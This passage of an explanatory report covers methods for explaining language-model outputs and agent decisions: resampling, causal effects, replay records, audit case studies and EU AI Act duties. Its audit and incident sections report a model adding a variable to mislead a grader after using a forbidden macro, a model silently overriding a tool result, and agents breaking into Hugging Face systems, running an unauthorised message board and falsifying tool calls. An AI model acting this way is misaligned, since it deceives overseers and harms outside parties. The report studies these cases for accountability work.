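A high score means that a text resembles those that people labelled unfaithful, because training fits the distance between the two networks to the human labels. The score does not directly measure a mismatch between thought and text, since the vectors meant to represent the text also come from the model's activations. The labellers relied on observable signs, so they could have missed a convincing account of a computation that never took place.

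One result suggests that the score captures more than the training labels, which didn't distinguish post-hoc reasoning from spurious chains. Post-hoc reasoning correlated mainly with differences between the sentence vectors (0.58, compared with 0.22 for the links), and spurious chains mainly with differences between the links (0.61, compared with 0.24 for the vectors). An investigator could use the score to decide which texts to examine first, but would still need an intervention to show that a written step had no effect on the answer.

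### Giving one checkpoint's reasoning to another

A direct way to test whether the written reasoning matters is to give the same text to different models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) does this with checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint was trained on example answers. The final model also went through preference training and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

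Both models wrote out their reasoning for the same 100 addition problems. Dalton then gave each text, up to just before the final answer, to both models and recorded how often they answered correctly:

| Model giving the answer | No written reasoning | Reasoning from SFT | Reasoning from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final model | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The source of the text mattered more than which model received it. Dalton found no reliable evidence that the later training had changed how strongly a model responds to a text's source.

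The clearest evidence that the text affected the answer comes from ten problems. Both models solved them without written reasoning, but the SFT model had generated faulty reasoning for them. When Dalton replayed the faulty text, the SFT model repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems. The final model repeated it on seven and recovered the correct answer on three. The sample is small, and the models may have copied an answer stated in the text instead of calculating it from the steps. Either way, activations at the prompt alone would not have explained those wrong answers.

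When Dalton gave both models only the first two-thirds of the reasoning and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to between 17 and 22 per cent, although both could answer almost every problem with no reasoning at all. A half-finished calculation apparently makes a model more likely to answer with an intermediate result. A wrong answer after an interruption therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information for the right one.

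Dalton also tried to control the calculation from inside. In column addition, a carry is the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to 10 or more. At the last token of the prompt, linear probes identified the carry into a column 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. But three kinds of intervention failed to change the carry reliably:

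- Moving the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it the same distance in random directions.
- A search for the part of the activation that holds the carry selected about half of its 4,096 dimensions. Swapping that part between problems gave the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 test pairs for SFT and 12.5 per cent for the final model.
- Patching the layer-27 states of the eight tokens before the relevant column never gave the full predicted answer in 64 test pairs.

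Given these results, the carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed, or the models may not use a separate carry at all.

Blocking attention to parts of the text worked better. Dalton had the models continue a text written by the final model, but blocked their attention to the sentence that used a carry. This changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random sentence did. When he also blocked the sentence before it, which usually stated the carry, the final model's answers changed more often than when he blocked two random sentences. The two sentences are redundant, like two attention heads that each copy "Rome", so testing sentences one at a time would have missed them. Blocking both also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry may not explain the whole effect.

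In the same study, blocking carry sentences changed SFT's predictions less than the final model's when the text was held fixed. But when the models wrote their own continuations, blocking the pair of sentences disrupted both models by similar amounts. Dalton suggests that changes that look small along a fixed text can build up as a model generates the following steps itself.

### Resampling a sentence or an action

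Resampling measures effects that pass through the text. The investigator replaces one sentence or action, lets the run continue from there, and compares the outcomes. A single continuation could differ by chance, so the investigator samples many continuations.

Suppose an agent approved a refund after writing "The receipt looks valid", and the investigator wants to know whether that sentence mattered. The investigator runs 100 continuations from the original sentence and another 100 from replacement sentences. If 80 of the first hundred end in approval and 55 of the second (invented numbers), the estimated effect is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is

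$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.064,$$

so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 38 points.

The choice of replacement sentence determines what the test measures. Resampling from the model at the same point gives sentences it might have written, but many will mean the same as the original and dilute the effect. A sentence the investigator chooses can give a sharper contrast, but the model might never have produced it. Deleting the sentence can also leave text unlike anything the model would normally write. Mahale rejects deletion for this reason in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, and mainly resamples an agent's actions from the agent's own probabilities.

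Redundancy can hide an effect here too. If the model writes "The receipt is genuine" two sentences after the replacement, the outcome may stay the same even though the information was essential. The investigator should therefore check whether the continuations restate the content that was replaced.

Resampling needs no access to activations, but it can take a lot of compute. Testing each step of a 40-step agent run with 100 continuations requires 4,000 partial runs. An investigator can save effort by resampling first to find the steps that mattered and then building attribution graphs only for tokens in those steps.

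### Three effects in a four-step agent

Changing one step of an agent's run can change the agent's decisions at later steps. Mahale defines three effects of a step $k$ on the final result $Y$. Each compares the average of $Y$ after redrawing the step's action with the result $y$ of the recorded run.

The total effect with fresh randomness lets all later steps decide again with new random numbers:

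$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn},\ u_{>k} \text{ redrawn}\big] - y.$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $u_{>k}$ stands for the random numbers used by all later steps. The total effect with the original randomness also lets the later steps respond, but gives them the random numbers from the recorded run:

$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{orig}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn},\ u_{>k} = u_{>k}^{\text{recorded}}\big] - y.$$

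The direct effect holds the later actions themselves fixed:

$$\mathrm{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn},\ a_{>k} = a_{>k}^{\text{recorded}}\big] - y.$$

Subtracting the direct effect from $\mathrm{TE}_{\text{orig}}$ gives the mediated effect, which is the part that passed through later decisions.

To compare these measures, Mahale built an imaginary agent with four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that have no influence on anything. Step 1, also a coin flip, stands for a retrieval. Step 3 stands for a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. It copies the value if its random number $u_3$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, is below 0.9. The result is

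$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3.$$

In the recorded run, the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $u_3$ was 0.770, so the result was 1. The effects are:

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

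With fresh randomness, step 0 looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Redrawing step 0 also repeats the retrieval's coin flip, which lowers the average result from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself causes the same drop. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal for every possible recorded run of this agent, so more samples would not separate them. The effects of steps 2 and 3 are also always equal.

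Redrawing step 0 with the original randomness changes nothing, because the retrieval's coin flip comes out the same. If the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, 0.770 is still below 0.9, so the tool call copies the new value and the result falls to 0. A new coin flip for the retrieval gives 0 half the time, so the average effect of redrawing it is −0.50. Half of this effect is direct, because changing the retrieval to 0 while holding the tool call at 1 lowers the result only to 0.5, for an average effect of −0.25.

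Much of the problem with fresh randomness comes from comparing many new runs with a single recorded one. The refund example instead compared two sets of new continuations. On Mahale's agent, that comparison gives step 0 an effect of 0, because the average is 0.5 whether or not the step keeps its recorded value. For the retrieval, continuations average 0.95 from the recorded value and 0.5 from a redrawn one, an effect of −0.45. This distinguishes the two steps without any record of the random numbers. But it measures the retrieval's average effect from that point on, while reusing the original randomness shows what would have happened in this particular run.

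Mahale calculated the values in the table by hand from the agent's equations, and simulations of the same agent match them. The values were not measured on a deployed system. Mahale planned an experiment on a live, regulated decision system to test whether the steps that monitoring software makes prominent, such as those that take longest or produce the most text, also have the largest effects. No such system was available, so Mahale published the plan without results.

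### When a decisive step has an effect of zero

A step with no influence always has an effect of exactly zero when later steps reuse their original random numbers, but a zero effect doesn't prove that the step had no influence. If $u_3$ had been 0.95 in the recorded run, the tool call would have reversed the retrieval's value, giving $a_1 = 1$, $a_3 = 0$ and a result of 0.5. Changing the retrieval to 0 would then change the tool call to 1. These changes cancel, so the result stays at 0.5 and the total effect is zero.

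The direct effect shows that the retrieval affected the result. With the tool call held at 0, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 lowers the result from 0.5 to 0, for an average effect of −0.25. This kind of cancellation occurs in about one run in ten, and it is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the result. The total effect with fresh randomness is also zero in these runs, so neither total effect reveals the retrieval's influence.

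Resampling can also give an effect of zero when an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, because redrawing the action returns the original however important it was. This applies to any model call at temperature zero, apart from small numerical differences. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never did, the test can't show whether the action mattered, and the investigator has to force a different one.

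A weakness of direct effects is that they may describe runs the agent would rarely produce. For example, holding the tool call at 1 while changing the retrieval to 0 creates a combination that the agent would produce only one time in ten. If the later step responded more reliably to the earlier one, the combination would be even rarer and might almost never happen. A patch can similarly put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

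Reporting the mediated effect as a share of the total fails if the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale gives an example with a direct effect of −0.10 and a total effect of +0.30, so the mediated effect is +0.40, or 133 per cent of the total. This could happen in practice if a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a warning. Reporting both effects with their signs avoids the problem.

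Investigators can also disagree because they are asking different questions. Mahale compared selecting the step with the largest total effect to Jaineet Shah's rule of selecting the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, while the retrieval had the largest effect with original randomness in 52. A report that names "the cause" has to specify whether it means the step where the outcome became settled, here the tool call, or the step where the difference came from, here the retrieval.

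### Reusing random numbers in a language model

Reusing randomness is harder when each step generates text. One way to sample a token is to lay the probabilities of all tokens end to end as segments between 0 and 1, then pick the token whose segment contains a random number. Changing an earlier step slightly changes these probabilities. If the first token's probability grows, the later boundaries move, and the same random number can select an unrelated token.

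Mahale measured this on invented distributions over 32 tokens. In one test, the two distributions differed by 0.18 in total variation distance, which means 18 per cent of the probability had moved to other tokens. Reusing the random number gave the same token 41 per cent of the time. Maximal coupling, which repeats the original token as often as the two distributions allow, gave the same token 82 per cent of the time. To do this, it needs both distributions at every draw.

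The advantage of maximal coupling can be much larger with a realistic vocabulary. At the same distance, maximal coupling's rate of agreement stays at 82 per cent for any number of tokens, while the rate for simple reuse fell as low as 0.44 per cent in tests with up to 100,000 tokens. These tests did not involve a language model. Software that uses the Gumbel-max trick samples differently, so its rate of agreement would also differ.

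Any mismatch adds differences that the changed step didn't cause, and so does rounding, as in any replay. Mahale therefore recommends replaying the run unchanged and ignoring any effect smaller than the differences that appear in that replay.

### What an agent's record must contain

Mahale derives a list of required records from these calculations. Any replay needs some of them, but several are specific to agents.

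To reconstruct the run, the operator has to keep:

- an identifier for the run, the number of each step, and which earlier step's output it used
- the type of each step: model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch
- the input and output of each step, or a hash of them with the content stored elsewhere
- the rule that turned the run into a decision. The rule must not call a model, because the model's own randomness would then mix with the effect under study.

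To run a changed version and compare it with the original, the operator also needs:

- a key for each random draw, calculated only from the run, the step and the number of the repetition. If the random numbers depend on the order of calls, a changed run will use different ones, and the investigator will be measuring the effect with fresh randomness without knowing it.
- the token probabilities at each model step, for maximal coupling
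- the details of the model and server that any replay needs, including whether the server used batch-invariant kernels
- a label for each tool that says whether it is safe to run again. A search may be, but a bank transfer is not. The replay has to refuse to repeat an unsafe action and record that it refused.
- any outside data that a tool read, with the time

Three further requirements help the findings stand up to a challenge:

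- The operator keeps the run's record for as long as the system's technical documentation.
- If several companies ran parts of the agent, they use a shared identifier and state who holds which part.
- Reports give effects with their signs, and say how often a calculated share was undefined.

According to Mahale, most monitoring software already records enough to reconstruct a run, but not enough to test how a change would have affected it. The random keys are the most urgent addition, because an operator can easily include them when designing the system but cannot add them to a run afterwards. The token probabilities take the most storage. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing all of them in 16 bits would take about 257 kB per token, nearly as much as the residual stream after every layer. An operator that keeps the weights can instead recompute them by replaying the run, apart from rounding differences.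 Without the probabilities, attribution is still possible, but estimates of mediated effects are less precise.

No operator has yet tried to meet the full list, and Mahale's cost estimates are reasoned rather than measured.

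## Using traces in audits, incident investigations and legal explanations

Mahale's list describes what operators should record in future, but developers and outside investigators have already had to explain model behaviour with the evidence they had. Anthropic did this in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. They used these descriptions to suggest explanations, then looked for support from other methods.

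### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in these cases the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was not English. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

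Because these references appeared so early and persistently, the researchers suspected faulty training data, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They later found such examples. This is good corroboration, because the autoencoder could have produced a false description but could not have produced the training examples. To measure how much of the behaviour the faulty examples caused, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without them.

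In the second case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

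An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for 92 at the tool's output did. But such graphs take the attention pattern as given, so this one doesn't explain why the model favoured its own answer. The conclusion about deception is also weaker, because it relies on a topic not appearing in earlier descriptions, which often leave things out.

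The third question was whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description called the situation a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers tried to make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

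They made a vector by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations, adding this vector to the model's activations increased references to testing, and subtracting it reduced them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. References to testing fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

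The first experiment mainly shows that the autoencoder can detect this vector when someone adds it. The rewritten prompts are closer to normal use, but their effects were less clear. Together, the two results support using the descriptions to compare evaluations. They don't show how often recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, which is what someone relying on the safety results would most want to know.

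### Reasoning about a grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe an output from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. A training task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The descriptions referred to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

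The researchers studied this kind of behaviour by intervening on Opus 4.6 in a much simpler task. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the model's state at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting change to the model's state at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

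The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so it did more than make the words of the desired answer more likely. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment makes the explanation of the Mythos output more plausible, but it used a different model and a different task. The published evidence about the macro itself is a reading rather than an experimental test.

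### An auditing benchmark

The benchmark for auditing agents used the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, which exploited supposed biases in reward models, so the benchmark's results aren't about Opus 4.6. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the altered model, used its tools to examine the model's internal states, and wrote a report. To succeed, the report had to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and establish that the model knew they exploited documented biases.

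The value of the internal evidence depended on what else the agent could search:

| Training data available | Result of adding a natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| All of it | Agents identified the root cause more often |
| Only the first stage, which contained the documents about the biases | No benefit, because a text search found the documents almost immediately |

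Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Agents with data from only the first stage did better than agents with data from all stages, because those with all the data mostly searched the later stages. Natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers had added a rule to an earlier grading scheme so that evidence from internal states would get proper credit, then adjusted the scheme until it matched their own verdicts on 22 reports. This was reasonable for a test of internal evidence, but the success rates depend partly on what the researchers counted as proof.

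### Sparse features behind misaligned answers

OpenAI has used activations to look for the cause of a recurring fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) began with prompts that a model sometimes answered badly and sometimes acceptably. They looked for sparse features that made the bad answer more likely than the acceptable one. Both answers came from the same model and prompt, so the researchers didn't need an earlier version of the model for comparison.

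Their sparse autoencoders typically have 2 million features, too many to switch off one at a time. They therefore used a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, the score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss rises as the answer becomes less likely, so the score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation returned to its average along the feature's direction.

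Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activation is 4 above its average in that direction, and that the gradient along the direction is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.05 for the good one. The scores are then 0.8 and −0.2, and the difference of 1.0 means that the feature favoured the bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over tokens and pairs of answers, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

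They did this for two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned, and they compared 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. They then tested each selected feature by suppressing it in the faulty model or strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new answers.

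Many of the selected features changed the behaviour in the expected direction. They had larger effects on average than the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models. The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53 per cent in the first and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent in the second.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments, but described the answers the feature produced as provocative and incendiary. A label based only on the activating texts would not have shown the feature's relevance to the fault.

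The evidence is about a tendency across many answers. To explain one harmful answer, an investigator could use the same score to choose candidate features, but would then have to suppress those features on the prompt that produced the answer and check whether the answer became less likely.

### Records in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists two main sources of data: about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents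 had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The listed sources don't include activations. The investigators couldn't run the main model either, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident in August 2026. To study the models' behaviour, it reviewed written reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and evaluation runs. The company also mentions its "latest research techniques" without naming them, so it is unclear whether any of them used internal states.

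The public account of why the agents acted therefore comes mainly from what they wrote. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to want information about how the evaluation scored them more than they wanted the answers. The agents discussed this openly and at length, which makes the conclusion credible, but written reasoning can leave out influences on a decision.

OpenAI also tested the effect of the agents' circumstances. In a new evaluation based on the incident, the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the researchers used the software and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This intervention on the model's inputs and surroundings helps to show what would have prevented the behaviour, but it does not identify the internal states behind it.

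To check how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

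OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different logs. An investigator who plans to replay a run needs to know which log holds the tokens the model received. If an agent read a falsified tool result, that result belongs in the replay, even though the transcript misstates which command ran. A missing passage is a bigger problem, because the model's later internal states could depend on text that nobody has.

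OpenAI moved the affected versions of the model into restricted storage, so it may still be able to recompute some activations. It would have to be selective, because many transcripts run to millions of tokens, far too many for a natural language autoencoder to describe every state.

Even the written records were too long for people to read in full. Wijk and colleagues searched them using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Machine-written descriptions of activations would have added another large body of text with the same problem.

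### Explanations and logs under the EU AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explaining individual outputs. As adopted in 2024, Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

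In the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, neither Article 12 nor Article 86 mentions activations. Event logs can satisfy Article 12 without containing internal states, and an explanation of a system's role in a decision need not describe its circuits. Article 86 does not define how detailed a "meaningful" explanation must be, so activation evidence could support one, but the article does not specifically require it.

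The two provisions now apply from different dates. According to Mahale, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties on record-keeping, technical documentation and transparency from that date to 2 December 2027. The regulation's recitals cite delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. For sixteen months, people can request explanations of decisions by systems that do not yet have to keep the logs needed to support those explanations.

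Mahale argues that the required records will still leave a gap. An agent's outcome can become settled at one step because of a difference that arose at another, and the records would not show which of the two steps an explanation had identified. Claims about circuits raise a further difficulty, because a second competent analyst might reach a different conclusion from the same model.

The organisation that owes the explanation may also be unable to examine the model's internals. A bank using a closed model through an online service doesn't have the weights and can't replay the run to record its activations, so any activation evidence has to come from the model's developer. The bank can still change the input and see how the output changes, provided the same version of the model remains available.

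### A report on one output

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers to advise loan officers. The model recommends "decline" for one application, and the applicant asks why. The investigator takes "refer", which would send the case to a specialist, as the alternative. The findings might look like this, with all details invented:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The model received an application of 1,840 tokens and wrote "decline" at temperature zero. The logit for "decline" was 2.1 above the logit for "refer". | Recorded |
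| A replay with the same weights and type of GPU also gave a lead of 2.1. The activation fingerprints differed by no more than in known honest runs. | Recomputed |
| The application reported seven months without work. Descriptions of the layer-20 states at that sentence mentioned a career break at 9 of 12 tokens and maternity leave at 6. The application did not mention maternity leave. | Read |
| When the sentence reported continuous employment instead, with the same number of tokens, the model wrote "refer", which led by 0.6. | Tested by intervention |
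| Copying the 12 layer-20 states from the changed application into the original run reduced the lead of "decline" from 2.1 to 0.4. Equally large changes taken from 20 unrelated applications left it between 1.8 and 2.2. | Tested by intervention |
| Changing "maternity leave" to "study leave" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting difference to the states, moved the lead by 0.1. Random changes of the same size had similar effects. | Tested by intervention |

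The bank could tell the applicant that the reported gap in employment changed the recommendation, and that without it the model would have referred the case to a specialist. The test with the changed application is enough to support this statement. The activation tests also show that the model's states at the sentence about the gap carried much of the effect. Replacing them removed 1.7 points of the 2.7-point difference between the two applications, or about 63 per cent.

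The investigator has not explained the remaining 1.0. Attention may have carried information about the employment gap to later tokens before layer 20, and patching the original sentence at layer 20 would miss that information. The findings also don't show why the model treats the gap as a reason to decline. Explaining that would require evidence about its training.

The references to maternity leave need further investigation, because penalising an applicant for taking it could be unlawful discrimination. The autoencoder may have invented them, or inferred maternity leave from other details in the state. The failed edit doesn't show that the model ignored maternity leave, since it might use that information at another layer. A more direct test would be to run matched applications that give different reasons for the same gap, including maternity leave, and compare the recommendations.

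The trace ends at the word "decline", so it doesn't show whether the loan officer followed the recommendation or reached the same decision for other reasons. The bank has to establish that from the officer and its own files.
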